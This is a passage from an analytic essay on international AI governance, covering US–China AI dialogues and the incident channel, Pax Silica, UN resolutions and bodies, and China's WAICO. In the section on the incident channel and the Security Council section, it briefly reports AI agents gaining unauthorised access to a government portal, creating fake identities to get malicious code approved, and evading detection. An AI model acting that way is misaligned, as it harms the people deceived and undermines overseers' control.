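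Reports differ on whether Trump opposed "robust regulation" or "globalist regulation". IANS, drawing on notes from the White House press pool, uses "robust", while the Turkish state news agency uses "globalist" in Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026). The difference matters because opposition to robust regulation would cover strict American laws as well as treaties, whereas opposition to globalist regulation might not extend to laws passed by Congress. "Globalist" seems likelier, since Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) also describes his remarks as being about global rules, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had used the same word in September.

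Kratsios wrote then that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States had also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

An official can hold this position without believing that AI is safe. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). If he is right, a rule that slows American companies harms the United States, especially when a rival agrees to the rule and ignores it. Suppose both countries promised six months of testing for every new model. Journalists, courts and whistleblowers would probably expose an American company that skipped the tests, but a Chinese company might skip them without anyone abroad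 finding out. The United States would then have given up half a year of its lead for very little safety.

Chinese officials can reason in the same way. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. The two accusations can't both be right about the same warnings, which suggests that they came mostly from suspicion of the rival.

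This is really an argument against rules that nobody can check. The usual remedy is verification, and the Call for Control suggested an international institution that could enable it. Kratsios's position seems to rule out such a body. Two governments could still inspect each other without one, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their missile treaties, but neither Washington nor Beijing has announced anything similar for AI.

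The American preference for agreements among a few capable governments also has an exception. In June 2026 the State Department published a list of nearly three dozen countries that had joined an AI declaration under Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on the supply chains that AI depends on. They committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The declaration has more signatories than Bletchley's, and it is an international agreement about how governments should regulate AI. Washington evidently accepts common standards on regulation when they favour developers and objects only when they restrain them.

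### From Geneva to Beijing, 2024–2026

The US and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Both sides called them constructive, but the talks produced "no joint statement, no specific cooperation project, and no new rules framework", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached the first substantive understanding when they met in Lima that November. They agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and each government included the point in its own account of the meeting. MIRI, an American group that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, cites the agreement in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

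The understanding on nuclear launches shows what the national view can produce. The two presidents named a specific decision that only a few governments could ever take. Neither had to trust the other much to accept it, since no leader wants to hand that decision to a machine, and for the same reason they gave up little by agreeing. The understanding also leaves out the systems that inform the decision. If an AI warning system wrongly reports incoming missiles and a president has ten minutes to respond, a human still controls the launch but may have very little evidence besides the machine's report.

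The talks then depended on who held office. Three months after Trump's inauguration, according to the study from Sandia, his administration had not indicated whether it would continue them. The two governments agreed to a new dialogue only in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, who presented the dialogue as benefiting other countries too, saying that the "two leading AI powers" should work together so that AI would serve the "common welfare of the international community".

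Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the whole Beijing summit and found "a mutually useful ambiguity". Washington advertised deals, while Beijing advertised a doctrine of stability between great powers. Both used the phrase "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. Specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

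### The September texts side by side

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and each government then published its own list of results. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese list is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), where AI is the seventh item. The two lists' passages on AI are nearly identical.

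| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
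| Choice of term | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No mention |

The White House uses "superintelligence" (SI) as Trump's preferred name for AI, so the two texts probably cover the same systems. In AI research, the term usually means a system that far surpasses people at almost everything. Under that definition, a channel for "SI incidents" might go unused for years.

The governments differed over whether they had agreed on the name. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China respected the American "choice of the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The statement did not confirm what the White House had announced, and Beijing has continued to write "AI".

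The other differences are smaller. The American text implies that the dialogue already existed, while the Chinese text implies that the governments had decided to create it. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one. In both versions, the two governments promised only to "exchange views". Neither text mentions testing, thresholds or human control.

Xi said at the meeting that the two countries should ensure AI is "always under human control", ABC News reported. According to Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能* (2026), he also said that they should each use their strengths instead of guarding against one another, and Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that they should cooperate more. The leaders' language was close to that of the Call for Control, which had come out that same week, but none of it appears in the agreed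 paragraph.

The incident channel is the more practical half of the agreement. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on it in talks before the summit, where the American side proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan. Neither government has published a definition of an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

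ChinaTechNews describes two events from that summer that show why the definition matters. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. Both were worrying failures of control, but neither harmed China. Under the September texts, the United States could report both events to Beijing or neither.

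Berkowitz notes that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 the two countries also agreed on which kinds of nuclear accident they would immediately report to each other. The United States and China have so far agreed to have a channel, but not on which events should prompt its use.

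Even so, a line could be useful. If an AI agent running on an American company's servers broke into the control system of a Chinese power grid without anyone telling it to, officials in Beijing might have only hours to decide whether they were under attack. A call from Washington, with technical evidence, could persuade them that they were not. The evidence would be essential, because a government that had ordered the attack would make the same call. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw roughly this kind of value in the summit. They thought it had produced no major breakthrough, but that its working groups might stop disputes from escalating. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

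### Humans in military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Both remarks appear in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

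Neither government appears to have published a text of this understanding, so the main evidence for it is Bessent's description. He described it both as covering "any" military decision, which would include a drone choosing its route, and as covering only "major" actions. Later in the interview he returned to the narrower version, saying that no major military operation should be "launched without a human being involved". That is the safer reading, but it does not define "major" or cover what happens after the launch.

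The understanding is much broader than the one from Lima because it covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it may be weaker. In 2024 the presidents spoke of human "control" over a decision, while Bessent spoke of a human being "involved". An officer who approves a hundred targets in an hour because software recommended them is involved in each strike but arguably doesn't control them.

EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the US and China to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. This is compatible with what Bessent announced, but it is a general aim for all AI and doesn't confirm a specific rule about military operations. The only joint text the two leaders issued in Shenzhen that day, with President Vladimir Putin of Russia, doesn't confirm one either. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S.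 Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three presidents repeat that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on nuclear risks. They do not mention AI, though human control of nuclear weapons would have fitted naturally there.

Bessent insisted that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which attackers were using in cyberattacks. That week the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

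A country can consistently restrict a rival's technology while agreeing with that rival on how to avoid a war, as the United States did with the Soviet Union for decades. Bessent's claim about the American lead is more doubtful. Better American models may well help defenders find and repair weaknesses before Chinese attackers exploit them. But they protect much less against loss of control, because a model that its own developers cannot stop is dangerous whichever country built it. A developer hurrying to stay ahead also has less time to look for the problem.

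### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November, four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, the Pax Silica group's latest text. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists ten signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

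EconoTimes, relaying the Financial Times, counted nine governments. That is probably one too few, because Sputnik's *美国与其他九个国家签署保护人工智能技术的宣言* (2026), which draws on the State Department, lists the same ten as Combs. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》，美方试图借此减少对华供应链依赖* (2026) that Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission were also due to sign within days.

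The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration begin from what Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) calls a "shared understanding" about economic security, which they tie directly to national security. According to 金融界, they want diverse and trustworthy suppliers and agree to work together against economic coercion, supply disruptions and "non-market" practices. Governments usually use such phrases to refer to China.

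Their definitions are broad. "Sensitive technology" includes software, materials and technical knowledge, along with the components, raw materials and manufacturing methods behind them. "Critical infrastructure" covers ports, transport and logistics networks, communications, energy systems and digital platforms. The declaration could therefore apply to a port that ships chip-making machines or a power station that supplies a data centre. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said that a chip's design, the machines that make it and the port that ships it may all be in different countries.

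The State Department also plans five working groups on pro-innovation policies, the use of AI in important industries, supply-chain cooperation, a supply-chain security centre, and the security and resilience of technology.

The framing is very different from Bletchley's. In it, the problem is that a rival might steal the technology or cut off what partners need to build it, and success means that the partners keep their supplies and secrets. According to press accounts, the text is about who has AI and barely covers how the models behave.

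Within those limits the shared interest is unusually concrete. No single country makes an advanced chip from start to finish. If a country that refines most of the world's supply of an essential mineral stopped exporting it, Japan, South Korea and the United States would all lose production. A second refinery in Australia would help all three, so they have a reason to build it even if they disagree about the future of humanity.

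Many of the signatories don't regard this as the only interest they share. Five of the ten had also backed the Call for Control or the Paris Call that autumn. The European Commission signed the group's founding text for the EU in June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), and its president signed the Call for Control three months later. India signed the founding text on 20 February, during the week of its summit on sharing AI's benefits. At the ceremony, US official Jacob Helberg said the partnership would counter efforts that might constrain technological progress (News On AIR, *US Secretary Jacob Helberg Calls Pax Silica Declaration Blueprint for Future Innovation*, 2026).

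### What small deals leave out

China objected to the San Francisco Declaration within a day. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called AI the common wealth of all humanity and criticised closed and exclusive circles, according to 金融界. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, added that AI governance "cannot be defined and limited by a few countries" and that American and allied companies would lose customers if China were excluded.

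The declaration is meant to exclude China, so China has a stake in the complaint. The complaint is also awkward because China was then settling AI matters with Washington in bilateral meetings, although Beijing has proposed wider arrangements as well. But others have made the same criticism. Writing about India's membership, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that some observers called Pax Silica a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints, the places in a supply chain where a few suppliers can cut everyone else off.

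These pacts can affect ordinary people who have no say in them. While the ten governments were signing, tens of thousands of Filipinos were protesting against a proposed Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026). The Philippines was not one of the ten, and the people who would live next to the hub did not help decide what the supply chain was meant to secure.

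Defenders of small deals can answer that a deal should include the countries needed to do its job. Only Washington can order an American laboratory to stop, and only Beijing can order a Chinese one to stop. If an AI agent broke into a power grid and one of those governments suspected the other, ninety more signatures on a declaration would not help, and waiting for ninety governments to agree could leave the two with no channel for talking to each other. This reply is convincing for crises between the two strongest developers. If their rivalry makes them both careless, an understanding between them could also protect many countries that did not sign it.

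It is less convincing as a description of the deals they have made. The September paragraph doesn't define an incident and the November understanding has no public text, although small groups are supposed to be able to agree on specifics. The Paris Call, with eighteen signatories, is much more detailed. The rivalry itself may be what makes agreement difficult. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

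Great powers can also find common interests that are bad for everyone else. In their Shenzhen declaration, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies "must not abuse their jurisdiction". None of the three countries belongs to the court, though most other countries do, and the court has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest. On AI, the United States and China might likewise agree that neither would pay for damage that its companies' models cause abroad. Such an agreement would be narrow, specific and easy for both to keep, but it would leave the countries that suffered the damage worse off.

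Some analysts told ABC News that modest steps could lead to deeper cooperation, which is perhaps the best hope for countries outside the deals. But Kratsios has said that he wants to prevent American diplomacy from growing into global governance, so anyone who defends the bilateral deals as a first step is relying on a later step that Washington opposes. Sharing warnings might be an exception, because the two governments could pass serious incident alerts to the countries at risk without accepting any rule about their own AI development.

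## The view that all states must have an equal say: the United Nations, China and BRICS

China's objection to the San Francisco Declaration is that closed groups should not decide matters that belong to everyone. It draws on the principle of "sovereign equality" among member states, which is the basis of the United Nations Charter of 1945. Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. Governments that apply this principle to AI argue that only a body open to every state can speak for humanity, and that the common interest includes each country's right to develop its own AI.

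The argument for a universal body is that rules written by a few countries tend to suit those countries, even when the drafters mean well. Suppose the leading AI powers agreed that nobody could train a large model without $50 million worth of safety tests. A company that spends $10 billion a year would hardly notice, while a group of universities in Nairobi would have to give up. The rule might still be right, since a model can be dangerous whoever trains it. But the drafters would have had little reason to look for a cheaper way to get the same safety, such as a testing centre that poorer countries could share. A Kenyan delegate would probably have raised the issue early in the talks.

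The right to develop AI is harder to define. It could mean that no country may obstruct another's progress, for instance by refusing to sell it chips, or that richer countries must help poorer ones catch up. Equality doesn't by itself favour building more AI, because a rule that stopped every country from training a certain kind of model would treat them all alike.

### Two resolutions in 2024

The United States led *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), the first of two General Assembly resolutions on AI that year. Its draft listed 55 sponsors. By 21 March, when the Assembly adopted it, more than 120 countries besides the United States had backed it, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. The Assembly adopted it without a vote, which means that no member insisted on one,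 though some governments may still have disagreed with parts of the text.

The Assembly's goal is "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that speeds up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals. Under the resolution, members should promote such systems "for the benefit of all", with "specific consideration of developing countries and leaving no one behind". According to the UN press record, the American representative mentioned "many existential challenges" when introducing the text, but the resolution's language is milder. The closest it comes is a phrase about "accidents and compound threats from malicious actors".

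In the firmest passage, the Assembly "calls upon" all members to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". This is still a request, but requests to stop doing something are rare in these texts.

China led the second resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the Assembly adopted on 1 July, again without a vote. Its most distinctive statement is that "Member States should enjoy equal opportunities" in designing, developing and using AI. The beneficiaries in that statement are states, but China's ambassador, Fu Cong, argued for the resolution by saying that most people, especially in developing countries, had not yet had real access to AI, according to China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates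 equitable access to benefits* (2024).

China Daily also highlighted the July resolution's call for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. The American-led resolution adopted in March has nearly the same wording. It recognised "the need for increased collaboration" to promote such an environment, while the July resolution went slightly further and called on the international community to provide one. The July call can easily be read as a complaint about American limits on chip sales, but neither resolution defines discrimination, and the United States can say that its restrictions are about security.

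Both resolutions support transferring technology to poorer countries only "on mutually agreed terms", so a company that owns a technology may refuse to share it. The July resolution also encourages more financing and training without naming a sum. In these texts, the right to develop AI is therefore mainly an opportunity that others shouldn't block, and nobody has a duty to pay for it.

The July resolution repeats that human rights "must be respected" but omits the request to stop using systems that violate them. The Assembly instead notes with concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" and the UN Charter could hinder AI development. This probably alludes to sanctions and export controls.

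Neither resolution covers military AI. The American-led text covers only systems "in the non-military domain", and the Chinese-led one "does not touch" development or use for military purposes. The Assembly handles military AI in separate resolutions, including one from December 2024. This split made agreement easier, but it doesn't fit the technology very well, because an army and a hospital can use the same general-purpose model.

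### The Global Digital Compact

That September, governments at the UN adopted the *Global Digital Compact* as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. One of its five objectives is to "enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity". The governments want this governance to have "the full and equal representation of all countries, especially developing countries". Companies, scientists and campaign groups should have "meaningful participation", which is a lesser role than representation.

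This is the clearest expression of the equal-say view in the UN texts, but it does not give the UN the sole right to define common interests. The governments write that the UN has "an important role to play" and that their work should "complement" efforts elsewhere. The Assembly had likewise acknowledged in the American-led resolution that the UN system "uniquely contributes to reaching global consensus". A government could accept both statements and still think that a summit of 28 countries, or even ten, can identify a common interest. The stronger claim that only the UN may do so comes mainly from Chinese diplomacy.

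The Compact also recognises "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known", but doesn't describe them. It commits to creating a scientific panel and an annual dialogue. An Assembly resolution on these matters is no more binding on states than a summit declaration, but it can set up UN bodies.

### A panel of forty and an annual meeting

The UN General Assembly took almost another year to agree on how the bodies would work. It set out their mandates on 26 August 2025 in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

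The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN secretary-general recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, so they must come from at least 20 countries. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. Candidates must disclose financial and other conflicts of interest.

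The panel reviews existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and issues one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel could therefore report that a certain kind of model often deceives its testers and that existing safeguards seldom catch the deception, but it couldn't tell governments to ban such models.

The limit on nationality has a drawback, because much of the expertise on frontier models is in a few American and Chinese institutions. But, as with the joint scientific report that came out of Bletchley, governments will find a warning harder to dismiss if experts from many countries helped write it.

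The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and others that lasts up to two days. Its stated purpose is to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and "to closing the digital divides between and within countries". Safe AI is first on its list of seven topics, which also includes gaps in capacity, human rights, open-source models and "robust human oversight".

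The co-chairs write a summary of each Dialogue. The second Dialogue ends this early phase, and before then its co-chairs must also consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas". This is the only point in the mandate where states would negotiate a shared position on substance. At a review during the session that begins in September 2027, the Assembly can then decide whether the two bodies should continue.

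The negotiators made the military exclusion stricter as they revised the text. In a June 2025 draft (UN, 2025), they described only the Compact's aims as non-military. By 17 July, they had limited "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" to the non-military domain in a later draft (UN, 2025), and the Assembly kept that limit.

| UN text | Adopted | Who is to benefit | Main goal |
|---|---|---|---|
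| American-led resolution (78/265) | 21 March 2024 | "all", with "no one" left behind | Safe AI that speeds up sustainable development |
| Chinese-led resolution (78/311) | 1 July 2024 | "Member States", "developing countries" | "Equal opportunities" and help with building capacity |
| Global Digital Compact | 22 September 2024 | "humanity" | Better international governance, with all countries represented |
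| Panel and Dialogue resolution (79/325) | 26 August 2025 | Developing countries, people on both sides of the digital divide | Shared scientific understanding and open discussion |

All four texts refer to digital divides within countries as well as between them. Seats and co-chair positions can be shared among countries, but nothing in the two bodies' design gives a poor region the same standing as its country's capital.

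### What came out of Geneva

The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that Egriselda López, the Salvadoran co-chair, had described the Dialogue beforehand as a universal forum that should produce tangible outcomes.

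CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, with over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. Its figures may be higher because they are based on registrations or include people who came for the neighbouring events. By either count, roughly six times as many countries took part as at Bletchley.

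The Dialogue's written product is the Co-Chairs' Summary, which is the work of two people and which the 163 delegations have not agreed to. According to CADE, the co-chairs identified "emerging areas of convergence", including the protection of children and human rights. They also stressed that developing countries need the capacity "to develop, shape and govern AI", as well as access to it. A country with access can run a foreign model in its hospitals, but it needs capacity to test the model, adapt it to local languages or build a different one. The New Delhi Declaration deals mostly with affordable access, which is easier to provide than capacity.

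Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue, giving developing nations equal standing* reported that every government would take part "with equal standing, not as observers". The article's headline calls this a first, although every member already had the same vote on the two Assembly resolutions. Equal standing also brings no funding. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) for commitments "backed by financing & measurable progress". The Assembly had told the UN to support both bodies "within existing resources" and had left voluntary donors to fund poorer delegations' travel.

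The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. If its co-chairs fail to get governments to agree on anything, the UN will have a meeting where every country can speak, but no common position.

### The Security Council, September 2026

The Security Council took up the subject on 23 September, the same week as the Trump–Xi summit. France, which held the rotating presidency, convened the meeting. The Council is the least equal part of the UN, because it has only 15 members and five of them (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto any resolution.

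The four guest speakers were Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN panel, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. None came from a developing country. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio described systems acting against instructions and trying to evade detection. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026) reports that he also called for governments to license frontier AI, which would require developers to get official permission.

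Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them aligned, monitored and safe. Like Bengio, he wanted rapid reporting of incidents, along with common standards for measuring what models can do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed ways for states to assess frontier models and verify compliance.

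Amodei's first suggestion suits a universal body because no government would openly defend using AI to make biological weapons, and most have already renounced such weapons by treaty. Altman's standards would be harder to agree on because they would affect what particular companies may build and sell.

In Xinhua's Chinese-language report, the governments were divided in familiar ways. France's foreign minister wanted states to write rules within the UN and create a global governance mechanism. Britain's foreign secretary asked for transparency from companies and better preparation for accidents. China's ambassador called for solidarity and equal attention to development and security. Michael Kratsios, for the United States, said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) described the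 American position as a rejection of international controls. Two years earlier, the American government had persuaded the Assembly to stress "the urgency of achieving global consensus" on safe AI.

Russia's representative agreed that human control came first, but he wanted each state to choose its own controls and any dialogue to proceed by consensus between governments. Under those terms, a single government could block a common rule, and outsiders who reported on its conduct would have no part in the dialogue.

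Xinhua's accounts describe speeches and proposals but no resolution or agreed statement, so the meeting's main result was a public record of the permanent members' positions. The Council discussed AI again on 24 November, this time focusing on its effects on war. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), UN secretary-general António Guterres told the Council that "killer robots must have no place in our future". Neither the panel's mandate nor the Dialogue's covers that subject.

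### What China has proposed

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In it, China's government states that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have equal rights to develop and use AI, a claim Wu Zhaohui repeated at Bletchley. The initiative opposes "exclusive groups" that hold other countries back, supports discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI, and calls for AI to stay under human control. It therefore includes parts of the danger and control views, but within a framework where no country may tell another how to govern itself.

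The Chinese phrase behind these proposals is usually translated as "a community with a shared future for mankind". In a speech at the UN in Geneva in January 2017, Xi used it to describe a world of peace, common security and shared prosperity, in which countries with different political systems learn from one another. He called sovereign equality the most important norm between states. People share a fate in this sense because war or disease in one country can ruin another, but they do not have to share political values or accept an authority above the state. The working members of Xi's "community" are governments, though an English reader may take the word to mean individuals with common rights.

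In July 2025, at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 points. Many are about growth, including digital infrastructure, data and the use of AI in industry. One covers safety, including risk assessment and sharing information about threats. Others support the Compact and the new UN bodies. At the conference, Premier Li Qiang warned of an AI "monopoly" and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*.

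Governments signed the agreement to establish WAICO a year later, on 16 July 2026. Unlike the declarations, the agreement is a treaty. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 29 founding signatories, including Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. The organisation is to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction for the benefit of all humanity" and to follow "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", a standard formula in Chinese diplomacy. Guterres attended the ceremony, but WAICO is independent of the UN and is based in Shanghai.

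The same conference produced an AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan and an International AI Ethical Governance Action Plan, which the Shanghai government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) describes as key outcomes. Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania, signed the WAICO agreement on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026). The standing committee of China's national legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, making China the first country to do so. Xinhua then reported that WAICO had 38 founding members and quoted a foreign ministry spokesman who promised a focus on practical help for the Global South.

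WAICO has a Secretariat and a Council, which takes decisions. The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) explains that the Council needs two-thirds of its members present and must try for consensus. If they can't reach consensus, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. If all 38 founders join but only the minimum of 26 attend a session, 18 members, fewer than half, could pass a decision. WAICO was founded in the name of equal voice, but its rules allow members to outvote any country, including China.

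The thirty-eight countries that have joined WAICO are about a fifth of the UN's membership. Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, says that developing countries are seriously under-represented and that governance is fragmented. WAICO may help with under-representation, but it adds to the fragmentation because it is another organisation outside the UN. It is open to every state, as China's government stresses, but that doesn't yet entitle it to speak for the four-fifths that have not joined.

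### BRICS

The BRICS leaders issued a separate statement on the global governance of AI at their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. By then the group also included Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. The leaders wanted AI governance to centre on the UN and to meet the needs of all countries, including those of the Global South. They defended each country's right to make its own AI rules and build its own capacity. Like the Paris Statement of February 2025, their statement covers bias, jobs and the environment. It differs mainly in its emphasis on digital sovereignty, a state's authority over the technology and data within its borders.

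Among the BRICS members, Brazil, Russia and South Africa support WAICO, the Chinese-led body in Shanghai, but India does not. The Hungarian university site Ludovika attributes this partly to the WAICO membership of Pakistan, India's rival. India's absence matters because the country has the largest population in the world and had just hosted its own summit for the Global South. South Africa had also signed the Call for Control, so a government can back a Chinese-led body and still ask for firmer limits on frontier AI.

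The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group that includes China, Russia and India, uses similar language. Its leaders want to coordinate AI rules and standards "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty", according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

### Rights, influence and who holds the pen

Critics object that the principle of equality between states, which protects small countries from powerful ones, can also shield governments that mistreat their own people. For example, if outsiders complain that a government is using facial recognition to follow members of a religious minority, its diplomats can reply that each country chooses its own path and that criticism is interference. When the Pact for the Future came up for adoption in 2024, Russia and a few allies tried to add a sentence on keeping the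 UN out of states' domestic affairs. Most members refused to consider it.

In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, from the Central European think tank CEIAS, one contributor describes WAICO as built to "normalize Beijing's alternative to rights-based AI governance". The contributor is especially worried that Serbia, a European state, is a founding member, alongside Russia and Belarus. Ludovika points out that Serbia has received substantial Chinese investment. A government in that position might vote with China without any pressure because it wants the next loan. But CEIAS also calls China's leadership on AI governance "more aspirational than impactful" so far, and another contributor doubts that WAICO should be understood as a norm-setting body at all. If WAICO mostly trains officials and shares models, China may gain goodwill and customers rather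 than control over the rules.

Universal membership evidently does not force negotiators to leave human rights out. In the Global Digital Compact, governments commit to "refrain from Internet shutdowns", although critics cited in the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact* say the Compact is not grounded firmly enough in human rights law. In the American-led resolution, the Assembly asks members to stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights. The much smaller group at New Delhi did not mention human rights. Universal membership does mean, however, that some of the governments making these promises are among the most likely to break them.

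Supporters of equal say also reply that only a few governments wrote the summit texts. Ten countries and the EU agreed on the Seoul Declaration, and nine governments signed the Paris Call, yet both groups wrote about risks to everyone. They argue that anyone who is suspicious when China hosts an organisation of 38 countries and calls its purpose the good of humanity should be equally suspicious of Britain, France and the United States, whose companies also stand to gain from the rules they favour.

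The UN negotiations were also much better documented in public than those in New Delhi. The UN posted successive drafts of the panel's mandate while governments were still negotiating it, so anyone can trace how the military exclusion changed.

This reply works better for the UN than for WAICO. The Assembly's members can amend texts that China proposes, as they have amended American ones. WAICO's members can formally outvote China, but China hosts the organisation and has led its creation from the start. In a new body with poor members, paying for the Secretariat may bring more influence than voting in the Council.

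## Whose interests count as humanity's?

Governments that hold any of the five views write declarations on behalf of people who did not sign them. These governments disagree about who those people are and what anyone owes them.

The texts seldom use the word "humanity". It is absent from the Bletchley Declaration, the three Seoul texts, the Call for Control and the Paris Call. The New Delhi participants used it three times, and it appears in the Global Digital Compact's passage on AI governance, quoted in The Irish Times' *A global pact to keep AI in check* (2024). Elsewhere governments write of "all", "society", "citizens" or "our nations", which are different groups.

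| Text | Who shares the interest | What they gain or lose | Who must act | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | "All", in "our countries and globally" | Wellbeing; catastrophic harm | Governments; above all, developers | Data labellers, mining communities |
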